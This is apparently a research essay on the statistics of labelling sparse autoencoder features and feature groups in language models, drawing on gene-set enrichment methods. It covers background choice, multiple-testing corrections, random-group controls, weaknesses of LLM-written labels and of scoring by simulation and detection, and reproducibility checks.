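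Jedryszek and Crook's test of their labels shows how to choose a fair comparison. Zinc-binding sites in proteins consist largely of two amino acids, histidine and cysteine. A feature that fires on histidine anywhere would look like a zinc detector if one compared zinc sites with all other positions in a protein. They compared zinc sites only with other histidines and cysteines, and four features still fired at zinc sites 6 to 13 times as often as expected. For a group of dense features, the equivalent is to compare its members with other features that fire equally often.

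Features probably have exceptional links too, most obviously between near-duplicates, such as the features for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L" that Chanin and colleagues found. In a network based on decoder directions, such a pair might have a very strong link and nearly the same label, so that either label could be predicted from the other. An SAE with many such pairs could do very well in cross-validation even if labels hardly ever carried over between less similar features. To check for this, researchers could merge the near-duplicates, or delete each feature's strongest link, and then score the network again. A group that still scored well would be more like a protein complex, with many links supporting each label.

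## When does a standard label fit a group better than chance?

Biologists usually label a module as a whole, choosing from a fixed list of labels such as GO terms. Some of a module's members will share a label by luck, and a common label will turn up in almost any group. Biologists therefore use an enrichment test to check whether a label occurs more often in the module than chance predicts. The result depends heavily on how the researcher defines chance.

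### The enrichment test and its background

Suppose a group has n features, k of them with a certain label. They come from a background of N features, K of which have the label. The p-value is the probability that n features drawn at random from the background would include at least k with the label:

p = Σ C(K, x) · C(N − K, n − x) / C(N, n), summed from x = k to the smaller of n and K.

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric test, or Fisher's exact test.

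Suppose a researcher groups an SAE's features by running the model on a collection of text, and five of the 50 features in one group are labelled "code". How surprising that is depends on which features could have entered the group. If 160 of the SAE's 16,000 features have that label, a random group of 50 would contain half a code feature on average. But if only 2,000 features were ever active on the text, and 150 of those are code features because the text includes plenty of code, a random group of 50 active features would contain almost four.

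| | All features | Active features |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 16,000 | 2,000 |
| Labelled "code" | 160 | 150 |
| Expected in a group of 50 | 0.5 | 3.75 |
| p-value for five or more | 0.00014 | 0.32 |

The background should be the features that could have ended up in the group. A feature that never fired could not have co-activated with anything, so the second column is the fair test, and it gives no reason to label the group "code". The p-value in the first column is tiny because the text contained code, which the researcher already knew.

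Genes raise the same problem, because cells in any one tissue use only some of an organism's genes. Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022), in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, examined 235 analyses in 186 articles from 2019. Of the 197 analyses that needed a background list, only eight described an appropriate one. Most of the others didn't specify a list, so a few may have used an appropriate one. In seven data sets, the results with every known gene as the background were on average only 44% similar to the results with just the genes that the experiment could detect.

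It is less clear what to do with features that fire but have no label. Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora found in *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis* (2024) that some popular tools drop unlabelled genes from the background, which makes enrichment look weaker than it is. They treat this as an error, but correcting it made little difference in their simulations. The correction raised the share of true enrichments found by 2.9% and lowered precision (the share of reported enrichments that were true) by 1.3%.

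For features, it may be better to drop the unlabelled ones. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 active features have labels, 150 of them "code", and the group of 50 has 40 labelled members, eight of them "code". If the unlabelled features stay in, the expected number of code features in the group is 3.75 and p is about 0.03. Without them, the expected number is 6 and p is about 0.24. The group has more code features than expected in the first test mainly because a larger share of its members have labels.

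### Testing many labels

A researcher with 500 labels to try can expect up to 25 p-values below 0.05 by chance. The simplest safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Even the 0.00014 from the unfair test above becomes 0.07 with 500 labels.

A less strict method, due to Benjamini and Hochberg, controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those accepted. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which

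pᵢ ≤ 0.05 · i/m,

and accepts the first i labels. If 0.00014 were the third smallest of 500 p-values, its cut-off would be 0.0003 and the label would pass. With 100 groups to label, m is 50,000.

Wijesooriya and colleagues found that only 119 of the 221 analyses with a statistical test described a correction for multiple testing. In one data set, on liver cells exposed to high glucose, 39% of the terms that were significant without correction were no longer significant after it. Across a larger sample of 1,630 analyses, the quality of the method barely correlated with the journal's rank.

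Some researchers deliberately skip the correction for multiple tests. *Comparative Membranome Expression Analysis in Primary Tumors and Derived Cell Lines* (2010) reports uncorrected p-values on the grounds that gene sets overlap heavily, so the tests are not independent and the standard corrections would be too severe. Overlap does make the Bonferroni correction severe, but the correction is valid even when the tests are not independent. A researcher who finds it too strict can shuffle the group memberships many times, record the smallest p-value over all labels each time, and accept a real p-value only if it is smaller than 95% of those minimums. This accounts for both the overlap between labels and the number of tests.

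Some tools also count too few tests. Ziemann and colleagues describe tools that leave out every label with no members in the group, even though looking for a label and not finding it is also a test. The effect is worst for short lists. A supernode of three features with one label each has at most three different labels, so such a tool would correct for at most three tests when the researcher had in effect run 500. In simulations, fixing the count raised precision by 11.7% but reduced the number of true enrichments found by 16.6%.

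Readers also need to know how many labels passed the significance test. *Bias in microRNA functional enrichment analysis* (2015) examines 40 studies of microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes. All 40 used a standard procedure that reliably produces many significant GO terms. Several reported a few appealing terms without mentioning that hundreds of others were equally enriched.

### Members that are not independent

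The formula treats the members of a group as separate random draws, but a clustering algorithm grouped them because they were active together. Suppose the 2,000 active features come in 400 sets of five near-duplicates, and 30 of these sets are about code. If the algorithm never splits a set, a group of 50 features consists of ten sets. When ten of its features are about code, the formula gives a p-value of about 0.003. But those ten features make up only two sets, and ten sets drawn at random would include at least two about code roughly 17% of the time.

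Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, used simulations to show how large the error can get. Each simulated data set had two groups of ten subjects and 10,000 genes, divided into 100 sets of 100. No gene truly differed between the groups. They selected the genes that seemed to differ at a cut-off of 0.05, then tested every set for an excess of these genes. The table gives the share of sets that passed at each of three cut-offs for the set test. If the test were accurate, that share would equal the cut-off.

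| Correlation within each set | Cut-off 0.05 | Cut-off 0.001 | Cut-off 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.00058 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.00061 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.058 | 0.0070 | 0.00058 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.049 | 0.018 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.083 |

With a correlation of 0.5, sets passed the 0.001 cut-off 49 times as often as they should have. The error is worst at the strictest cut-offs, which researchers need when correcting for many labels. A correlation of 0.1 caused almost no error, so the test may be adequate for GO categories whose genes are only loosely coordinated. Modules are a much harder case because they are defined by high correlation. Goeman and Bühlmann warn that similar problems affect tests for GO terms in clusters.

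They also object that the p-value assumes the wrong kind of replication. Drawing genes at random imitates repeating an experiment with new genes and the same patients, whereas a real replication measures the same genes in new patients. They criticise the inventors of one method for saying it could give statistically meaningful results without any replication. Similarly, a researcher with 16,000 features could get a tiny p-value from a single document, but it would be no evidence about other documents.

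The recommended remedy is to shuffle the samples instead of the genes. To find out whether a feature group responds to formal writing, for example, a researcher could run the model on formal and informal letters and count the members whose activity differs between the two. The researcher would then randomly reassign the labels "formal" and "informal" to the letters, count again, and repeat this a thousand times. Each letter keeps all its activations, so shuffling preserves the correlations among features. Shuffling tokens would not work as well, because tokens from the same letter are not independent.

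### Some signal, or more than other groups?

Suppose 30% of all active features respond to the difference between formal and informal letters, and so do 15 of the 50 features in one group. Whether the group passes a test depends on the null hypothesis. Goeman and Bühlmann distinguish two kinds:

- The self-contained null hypothesis is that no member of the group responds. It is false here, and a good test should reject it.
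- The competitive null hypothesis is that members respond no more often than features outside the group. It is true here, since both rates are 30%.

The hypergeometric test is competitive. Goeman and Bühlmann prefer self-contained tests, because shuffling the samples gives valid p-values for those but not for competitive tests. Shuffling the letters creates data in which no feature responds, so it cannot show how the count would vary if many features responded and the group was typical.

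For labelling, however, the competitive question is usually the one that matters. "Formality" would be a misleading label for a group that responds to formality no more than the rest of the SAE does. Goeman and Bühlmann concede that a self-contained test may be uninteresting when almost every gene differs, as when biologists compare a cancer with healthy tissue. Research on breast cancer later provided an example.

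### Random groups of the same size

Cancer researchers often study a mechanism in cells or mice, find a set of genes whose expression reflects it, and check whether that set, called a signature, predicts how long patients survive. If it does, they take this as evidence that the mechanism matters in human cancer. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) tested three signatures that should have nothing to do with cancer. One came from the blood cells of people who had laughed after a meal, another from the brains of mice that had lost fights, and the third from skin cells at different places on the body. All three significantly predicted survival among 295 breast cancer patients.

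They then took 1,890 gene sets from a curated database and made a random set of the same size for each. At p < 0.05, 67% of the curated sets predicted survival, and so did 77% of the random ones. Finally, they compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random sets of its size. Only about 40% of the signatures did better than 95% of their random sets, and 11 did worse than the median random set.

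The main cause was cell division. Tumours with more dividing cells tend to be more dangerous, and 58% of the genes measured in these tumours correlated with an index of cell division. The index used the 1% of genes whose expression in healthy tissues best tracked PCNA, a standard marker of dividing cells. Adjusting the data for this index removed most of the predictive power of both published and random signatures. Deleting known cell-division genes from a signature did not solve the problem, because so many other genes also correlated with cell division.

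A simple model shows why large random sets do so well. If each of n genes has a correlation of r with a common factor and they are otherwise independent, their average has a correlation with that factor of

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r²).

Averaging a group of genes cancels variation particular to each gene and leaves what they share. If each gene has a correlation of 0.2 with a shared signal and the genes are otherwise independent, their average has a correlation with that signal of 0.54 for ten genes and 0.90 for 100. "Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome" found that more than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes were significant predictors of outcome.

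*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* (2013), which defends its own signature, objects that the three unrelated signatures had fairly weak effects and that Venet and colleagues tested them on only one group of patients. It argues that a random signature that succeeds in one group will fail in others. That would be true if the signature had succeeded by chance, but cell division matters in other groups of patients too. In a second group, 52% of the curated gene sets still predicted survival, and only 29% of the published signatures beat the top 5% of random sets.

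A signature can pass the stricter test. *Expression Profiling of Mitochondrial Voltage-Dependent Anion Channel-1 Associated Genes Predicts Recurrence-Free Survival* (2014) compares one signature with 1,000 random sets of the same size and gives p-values of 0.038 for breast cancer, 0.035 for colon cancer and 0.001 for lung cancer. *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* (2019) also reports that published signatures are more significant than random ones by an empirical p-value. The random sets therefore show that a significant association with survival is far too weak a test, but not that signatures are worthless.

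The same control would take little compute for features. Suppose the total activity of a group of 50 features predicts whether a model's answer is wrong, and a researcher wants to label the group "uncertainty". Wrong answers may be longer, or come from harder questions, and hundreds of features may reflect length or difficulty. The researcher should draw many random groups of 50 features that fire about as often as those in the real group, and count how many of these groups predict errors equally well. With 1,000 random groups, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. Testing 500 labels with a Bonferroni correction would require about 10,000 random groups, which is still a small computation.

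Random groups are an imperfect control because their members don't fire together as those of a real group do. By the formula above, a random group benefits from averaging 50 fairly independent features, but averaging 50 near-duplicates is little better than using one, so the control could be too harsh on tightly linked groups. Comparing each group with others of similar size from the same clustering would also be useful.

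### Annotation bias

Enrichment results also depend on how much each gene has been studied. Well-studied genes collect more GO terms, so a gene without a term may lack the function, or nobody may have looked for it. Annotations can change within months. *Characterizing the state of the art* (2013) compares annotations from early January 2011 with those that appeared while the organisers of a function-prediction contest waited to score the entries. An enrichment result therefore depends on the database version, yet Wijesooriya and colleagues found that only 18 of the 235 analyses they examined reported it.

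Multifunctional genes make this worse, because each one can raise the scores of dozens of terms at once. In *Using predictive specificity to determine when gene set analysis is biologically meaningful*, Ballouz, Pavlidis and Gillis (2016) found that such genes are likely to appear in the results of genomic studies, where they produce unspecific and fragile enrichments. According to *On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis* (2022), one of their proposals is to repeat the analysis while removing the most multifunctional genes and see which results remain.

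A label should not be treated as a description of a whole group if its significance depends on a couple of features, as it does in the first example. With five code features in a group of 50 and the whole SAE as the background, p is 0.00014. Removing one of the five raises p to about 0.0014, and removing two raises it to about 0.012.

The help page for ErmineJ, enrichment software from Pavlidis's laboratory, advises against simply filtering out multifunctional genes beforehand, because they are often important and there is no clear cutoff between them and other genes. The software measures whether the list of genes is biased towards multifunctional ones, and corrects for this only if it finds a bias and there are significant results to correct. It also gives each GO term an AUROC for how highly its genes rank in multifunctionality, where 0.5 means no bias. The page warns that even a weak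 bias can have strong effects, and that the most enriched term may be irrelevant to the experiment.

Giving each feature exactly one label would largely avoid the problem of multifunctionality, but some features are easier to name than others. A feature for Python code or the Golden Gate Bridge is easy to label, while one that helps a model keep track of a half-finished clause may get a vague label or none. Groups of easily named features will then seem enriched for many things, as in the example with 40 labelled members out of 50. The list of labels has a bias too. If programmers write it and 100 of its 500 entries concern software, a group will have far more chances to match a label about software than one about cooking. Labels can also change when someone revises the list or uses a different model to assign them, so researchers should record which versions of the list and model they used.

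The bias of GO directly affects the labels of features in biological models. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (Schuster, 2025) labelled SAE features from two models of gene expression in single cells. For each feature, the software found the genes whose predicted expression differed between cells where the feature was highly active and cells where it was inactive. It then tested those genes for GO terms against a suitable background, the 13,431 genes in the data.

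In the SAE for multiDGD, one of the two models, 82% of the 5,318 active features received at least one term, and the average was about 95 terms per feature. The most common terms were broad, such as "immune response", and at least one term applied to more than 2,500 features. These labels may well be true, since the cells came from bone marrow, where immune cells form, but they don't help much in telling one feature from another.

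Schuster kept terms with a p-value below 0.01. If this was the p-value before correction, as the description suggests, then testing the 2,499 different terms that turned up would give each feature up to about 25 of them by chance, even if the genes were independent. All 2,499 terms appeared again in an SAE for Geneformer, but when Schuster paired the features of the two SAEs by their terms, the pairs had an average similarity of only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Schuster suggests that the models may share a broad structure while their individual features have different functions. Alternatively, with thousands of features and a loose cut-off, most terms may match at least one feature in any SAE. Schuster acknowledges that GO is incomplete and favours well-studied genes.

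A good label should therefore also fit its group better than other labels. *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses* (2026) turns descriptions of genes and functions into lists of numbers and compares them. It checks whether a function is closer to the genes in its set than to genes outside it, and counts the match as specific only if the function ranks in the top 5% of all functions for that set. "Immune response" might pass the first check for thousands of bone marrow features, but it would be unlikely to pass the second unless it fit a feature's genes better than nearly all other functions.

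A label sometimes fits a group better than chance only because it overlaps with another label. In *Avoiding the pitfalls of gene set enrichment analysis with SetRank*, Simillion, Liechti and colleagues (2017) discard gene sets that are significant only for this reason. Suppose a feature group is enriched for both "code" and "Python". A researcher can remove the Python features from the group and the background and test "code" again. If the enrichment disappears, "Python" is the better label.

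## How far can labels written by language models be trusted?

An enrichment test needs a list of labels to choose from, and nobody has a complete list for the features inside a language model. Interpretability researchers therefore use another language model to write free-text labels. Biologists have begun to do the same for gene sets, partly because the sets that match no GO term well may be the ones most worth studying. But a language model can write a plausible label for almost any group, including one whose members have nothing in common.

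### Naming gene sets

Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, gave lists of genes to five language models and asked for a short name, a supporting essay and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each list. They told the models to answer "system of unrelated proteins" with a confidence of 0 if the genes seemed unrelated.

GPT-4 named 1,000 gene sets that GO's curators had already named. A separate model scored how similar in meaning GPT-4's name was to the curators' name and to every other process name in GO. GPT-4's name counted as a close match if the curators' name was among the 5% of GO names most similar to it. For the genes listed under "response to X-ray", GPT-4 proposed "DNA damage response and repair". The similarity was only 0.54, but this was still a close match because 99% of GO's names were less similar.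 In all, 60% of GPT-4's names were close matches. Another 13% matched a broader concept, such as "lipid metabolism and trafficking" for the genes listed under "negative regulation of triglyceride catabolic process". The 73% success rate in the paper's abstract includes both kinds. It probably overstates how well GPT-4 would name new gene sets, because GO has been public for over 20 years and GPT-4 had probably seen many of its names in training.

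The tests on sets without a clear theme are more informative. For each of 100 GO sets, Hu and colleagues made a contaminated version, with half its genes from the set and half drawn at random, and a version with only random genes. GPT-4 gave 96% of the real sets medium or high confidence and gave no name to 87% of the random ones. The other models often gave random sets high confidence, and Llama 2's confidence scores were not significantly lower for them. GPT-3.5 had named real sets about as well as GPT-4, so a model that names real groups well may still name meaningless ones.

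GPT-4 doesn't always refuse to name gene clusters that have no common function. If 150 of 300 clusters had none, it would still name about 20 of those 150 at this rate. Its confidence scores are also hard to interpret, and a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the name has an 80% chance of being right. Hu and colleagues chose their confidence bands after seeing where the scores clustered, and they count 0.82 to 0.86 as medium but 0.81 as low.

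For comparison, they ran an enrichment analysis on the same sets. It found a significant term for 27% of the random sets, although a well-calibrated correction for multiple tests should have kept this to about 5% at most. It also found terms for nearly all the contaminated sets. Half the genes in those sets do share a function, so these results are not really mistakes, but the term would describe the whole set poorly.

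Hu and colleagues then turned to 300 clusters from experiments on drugs, viral infections and protein interactions. GPT-4 named 135 of them and enrichment analysis named 229. GPT-4's names seemed more specific. When Hu and colleagues required an overlap of at least 20% between a cluster and the genes associated with its name, 21 of GPT-4's names passed, but only four from enrichment. However, the test favours GPT-4, because they counted the genes that GPT-4 cited in its own essay to support the name, whereas for enrichment they counted the cluster's genes that curators had annotated with the term.

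One cluster of 16 proteins shows the weaknesses of both GPT-4 labelling and enrichment analysis. GPT-4 named the cluster "regulation of cullin–RING ubiquitin ligase (CRL) complexes", and Hu and colleagues describe its essay as connecting all 16 proteins to such complexes. But the essay also states that four of the proteins, the WNK kinases, do not interact with these complexes directly. The top term from enrichment analysis was "negative regulation of pancreatic juice secretion", because the cluster happened to include three of the five genes with that annotation.

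Four scientists also checked 403 sentences from GPT-4's essays. They could verify 88%, while most of the rest were speculation about what a gene might do. When an automated search looked for supporting papers, 22% of its citations did not clearly support the sentence, judging by their titles and abstracts. All five models are now old, so newer ones would probably make fewer of these errors, but the random and contaminated sets would test a current model equally well.

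### Checking a name against evidence

A language model can also check its own claims against outside sources. In *GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 names a gene set with the prompt from Hu and colleagues, splits its answer into separate claims, and looks up the genes in 18 biological databases. It then marks each claim as supported, partially supported or refuted, and revises the name and essay. The researchers blocked the database each test set came from so that the system could not look up the answer.

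Across 1,106 gene sets, the system found support for 84% of nearly 16,000 claims and refuted 8%. People who reviewed 132 of its decisions judged 92% correct. Yet the names improved only slightly. The share that ranked in the top 10% of candidate names for similarity to the correct one rose from 74.5% to 76.9%. The number in the top 2% rose more, from 598 to 675. Evidently, many poor names don't come from false claims that a database can expose.

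One reason is that a name can be true of every gene in a set and still be too broad. Of the names for GO sets that had a similarity of 70% to 90% to the correct name, three quarters were even more similar to a broader term above it. Database lookups also cause some errors. Wang and colleagues describe correct names that the system rejected because the databases were incomplete, and wrong names that it accepted after checking them against an unsuitable database.

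For features, a researcher can instead test a label by running more text through the model, which gives more direct evidence than a database entry. *SAGE* (2025) describes an agent that proposes several explanations of a feature, tests them on the SAE and refines them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) includes a test of whether new texts that a language model writes from the label activate the feature.

### Simulation and detection

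Researchers usually score a feature's label by how well it predicts when the feature fires. In simulation, a language model reads the label and predicts the feature's activation at every token of some test texts. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations over all the tokens. In detection, the language model reads the label and decides which texts activate the feature. A variant called fuzzing marks certain tokens in each text and asks whether they fit the label. One way to score detection and fuzzing is by balanced accuracy:

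BA = ½ (share of positives accepted + share of negatives rejected).

In detection, the positives are texts that activate the feature and the negatives are texts that don't. Guessing scores 0.5.

These scores depend on which texts the researcher includes. Simulation tests often use a mixture of random texts and the texts that activate the feature most. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower simulation scores when the test used only random texts, although SAE features still did better than the alternatives. A label that fits a feature's strongest activations may be a poor guide to the weaker ones, which are often more common.

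### Broad labels and near misses

A label's detection score depends most on the choice of negatives, the texts that don't activate the feature. Suppose a feature fires only on Python function definitions, and a judge perfectly applies two labels, "code" and "Python function definitions", to 50 texts that activate it and 50 that don't. "Python function definitions" gets all 100 right. If the negatives are random texts, perhaps two of them contain code, so "code" gets about 98 right. If they are near misses, such as Python without a function definition, all 50 contain code, so "code" gets only 50 right.

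| | "Code" | "Python function definitions" |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts accepted | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Random negatives rejected | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Score with random negatives | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Near misses rejected | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Score with near misses | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A label that covers all the activating texts and a share q of the negatives scores 1 − q/2. A broad label therefore scores well whenever its topic is rare among the negatives, as most topics are in random text. Suppose code makes up 4% of all texts, and a feature fires on one text in 10,000, always code. The label "code" then scores 0.98, even though the feature fires on only one in 400 code texts.

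Near misses could come from the same topic, or from texts that activate a feature with a similar decoder direction. They shouldn't be too close, because even the best label will fail if the negatives are other function definitions on which the feature stays just below its cutoff.

It also helps to have a language model write texts that fit the label, as in *SAEExplainer*, and check whether they activate the feature. Texts about "code" would often fail to activate this feature, which would show that the label is too broad. But a label that is too narrow, such as "Python functions that sort lists", would pass this test, because every such text contains a function definition. Detection would reveal that error, because most of the texts that activate the feature would not fit the label.

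Another approach is to ask a judge to penalise vague wording. The grading instructions in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) give a precise explanation 5, a "vague umbrella label" 2, and a list of unrelated items 1, even if each example matches something on the list. This is a sensible way to discourage empty labels, but it can't fully replace near misses, because "Python function definitions" sounds precise even for a feature that fires on all code.

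### Scores that don't depend on the label

A test can also reveal its answers by accident. Chen (2026) studied fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a website that stores feature labels and their scores, in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. The site cuts each activating example to 17 tokens, usually with the strongest activation in the middle. Chen tried a rule that ignores both the label and the text and accepts an example if its middle token is marked. Over 500 features of GPT-2 Small, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

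Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them, and the rule's exact score depends on a guess about the software version. But a rule that only counts the marks doesn't need this guess, and it scored 0.969. Simulation has a similar weakness. In OpenAI's benchmark for labels of single neurons, the first five texts are always the ones on which the neuron is most active. Predicting activity on only those five texts scored 0.227, while GPT-4 scored 0.160 using the labels.

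Such rules, like node degree in gene networks, score well without using the information that the test is supposed to measure. The language models may not have used the middle-token rule, since they rarely made the same mistake in the few fuzzing examples where it gave the wrong answer. Even so, a score of 0.838 is weak evidence for the labels, because it might result from how the test was built.

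Chen's remedy is to report the best score a rule can get without the label, and repeat the test with the labels shuffled among features. On text cut at random places, one scoring model had an average correlation of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. A gap this large shows the score depends on the label. However, shuffling won't expose labels that are too broad. For a feature that fires on Python, "code" will still do much better than a random label such as "cooking".

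The score of any one label is also unstable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features from each of two language models repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = σ²(between features) / (σ²(between features) + σ²(within features)).

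A value above 0.75 is usually considered good. Rewording the labels had little effect on detection, with values of 0.82 and 0.93 for the two models. Drawing a new random sample of activating examples lowered these values to 0.18 and 0.07. Detection was still the most stable measure overall. Fuzzing was unreliable under every change, even rewording.

Low values can arise partly because the features have similar true scores, which leaves little variance between them to detect. But van der Ben and colleagues also found that, except in fuzzing, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another no more than chance would predict. Average scores were much steadier, with the mean detection score in one model staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. A researcher can therefore learn something from the average over a few hundred labels, but cannot assume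 that the highest-scoring labels are the trustworthy ones.

### Labels for untrained networks

Even a label that accurately predicts when a feature fires may reveal little about what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They had a language model label 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models, where labels for the random versions scored lower.

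A network with random weights can't have learned about rivers, but it still transforms the word "river" in a fairly consistent way. An SAE can therefore find a feature for that word, and a language model can label it correctly. When Heap and colleagues removed this consistency by replacing each token's input with fresh random noise every time the token occurred, label scores fell almost to chance. So a high score is not enough to attribute a feature to training, though the scores for the random networks are not a sign that the labels were wrong.

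To look for a difference that the scores missed, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If p(t) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its top examples, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t).

A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features respond to more abstract things. It tended to stay lower in the random models. High entropy alone is not evidence of abstraction, because the features in the noise experiment had it too. A feature is more likely to reflect learning if its activity is spread over many tokens and a label still predicts it well.

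In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a different control, keeping the trained language model but restricting what the SAE could learn. In one version, each decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Labels for this SAE's features had an average detection accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. The test used 50 activating texts and 50 random ones for each feature, so broad labels could have scored well for both SAEs.

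They conclude that a high score is not evidence of learned features, but this version still left a lot of room for learning. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any particular concept, yet a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to that random start can have a cosine of about 0.6 to the concept. The scores do depend on learning when the restriction is severe enough. When the researchers instead fixed the encoder at random, so that the SAE could not learn which patterns each feature responds to, only about 30% of features had labels with an accuracy above 0.7.

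Both controls would be useful for groups of features. A researcher could run the whole procedure, from clustering to labelling, on a random copy of the network. If the labels for the random copy's groups scored equally well, the scores would not be evidence that the original groups reflect anything the network learned.

### Labels for groups of features

In *Circuit Tracing*, people merged the features of an attribution graph into supernodes. In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, by Patel, Zhang and Hu, GPT-5 mini does this instead. It first describes each feature from five texts that activate the feature and the output tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges, renames or removes groups. The instructions let it leave features out and specify that "Ungrouped" is not a failure.

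They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated for Gemma-2-2B. For every group, whether made by a person, by the model or at random, a language model wrote a description from the descriptions of the members. They then scored it in two ways:

- In feature detection, a language model sees the group's description and ten feature descriptions, and has to pick the one that belongs to the group.
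- In text detection, it sees the group's description and ten texts, and has to pick the five that activate a member of the group.

| | Feature detection | Text detection | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human groups | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Model's groups, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Model's groups, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
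| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – |

The second row is the fairest comparison with people, because the groups are of similar size. The model leads by 14 points in feature detection, but this measure is partly circular, because the model formed its groups by comparing feature descriptions and feature detection tests whether those same descriptions go together. People may have grouped features for reasons that aren't in the descriptions, such as the features' positions in the graph. Text detection is more independent because it uses texts that activate the features, and there the model and the people are level. The result is good evidence that the automatic groups are about as easy to describe as human ones, but not that they are better. Grouping a large graph automatically costs about 60 cents, while doing it by hand takes a researcher one or two hours.

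The score of 93.4% for the full graphs is probably also due to wrong options that are easier to reject. In both tests, the wrong options are drawn from the ungrouped features. When the model has sorted every feature it classes as relevant, the leftovers are mostly features for things like punctuation and grammar, which are easy to rule out. When it is given only 50 features, or when a person stops after about 34, the leftovers may include features that would have fitted the group.

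The tests also don't check whether a label distinguishes neighbouring groups, since the wrong options never come from another group. In a graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one group might represent Texas and another nearby states. The label "Southern states" would score well for either group if the wrong options were punctuation features. Wrong options from the nearby-states group would show that the label is too broad for the Texas group.

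Patel and colleagues also tried 100 prompts of this kind, where the network probably has to identify a state or country before it can name the capital. The language model produced a group for the right state or country in 97 cases. This test is useful because the researchers knew which group to look for. However, the language model could have guessed the label, because it saw the prompt and the network's three most likely answers, and "Dallas" and "Austin" are enough to suggest Texas. It was instructed to take names only from the feature descriptions. A control that swapped in descriptions from a different prompt would show how often it still produces a "Texas" group. The researchers' interventions on these groups are better evidence that the features affect the answer. On arithmetic prompts, where earlier work had established the internal structure, the labels were too coarse to capture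 it.

The random groups in the table partly correspond to the random gene sets of Hu and colleagues. The language model had to describe every random group, so the test measures how bad the description is, not whether the model would have declined to give one. A closer match would allow the answer "no common theme" and would also include contaminated groups, which are real groups with half their members replaced by other features that fire equally often. A good label for a contaminated group would name what the original half has in common and list the members that don't fit. The test should also count refusals on real groups, because a model that always refused would do perfectly on random ones. GPT-4 declined to name 165 of the 300 experimental gene clusters, and nobody knows how many of those had a function that it missed.

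## Do the same groups appear when the analysis is repeated?

A label can describe a group accurately even if the group would disappear when someone repeated the analysis. Researchers can repeat an analysis in four ways:

- They can keep the data and change the random seed. K-means starts from random centres and an SAE from random weights, so either may end up with a different result.
- They can resample the data, for example by drawing half the samples or documents at random, to find out whether a few of them produced the group.
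- They can collect new data of the same kind, such as other patients or other documents.
- They can switch to another method, such as a different affinity or a different way of measuring expression.

Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues ran several of these checks on their ten groups of GPT-2 Small features. They compared groupings by the adjusted Rand index (ARI). If R is the share of feature pairs on which two groupings agree, either by putting the pair together or by keeping it apart, then

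ARI = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀),

where R₀ is the agreement expected by chance. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The groups barely changed when the researchers replaced their mixed text with Python code (0.944), although they had generated both from templates, and natural code might differ more. Grouping the same features by decoder angle gave an almost unrelated result (0.002).

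They also restarted k-means from ten random seeds and found that the purity of the groups barely changed. This is weak evidence that the groups were stable, because purity can stay almost the same when the groups change. When they removed every link from the token graphs, purity fell only from 0.757 to 0.754, but the new grouping had an ARI of just 0.088 with the old one. They used a single SAE throughout, so none of these checks could show whether the same features would appear in another SAE.

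### Module preservation

In *Is My Network Module Preserved and Reproducible?*, Langfelder, Luo and colleagues (2011) find gene modules by clustering a reference data set, then measure how the genes in each module are linked in a test data set. They do not cluster the test data and look for a module with the same members, because a failure to find one would be hard to interpret. A slightly different cut of the clustering tree may merge a module with its neighbour, even if its genes are as strongly linked as before.

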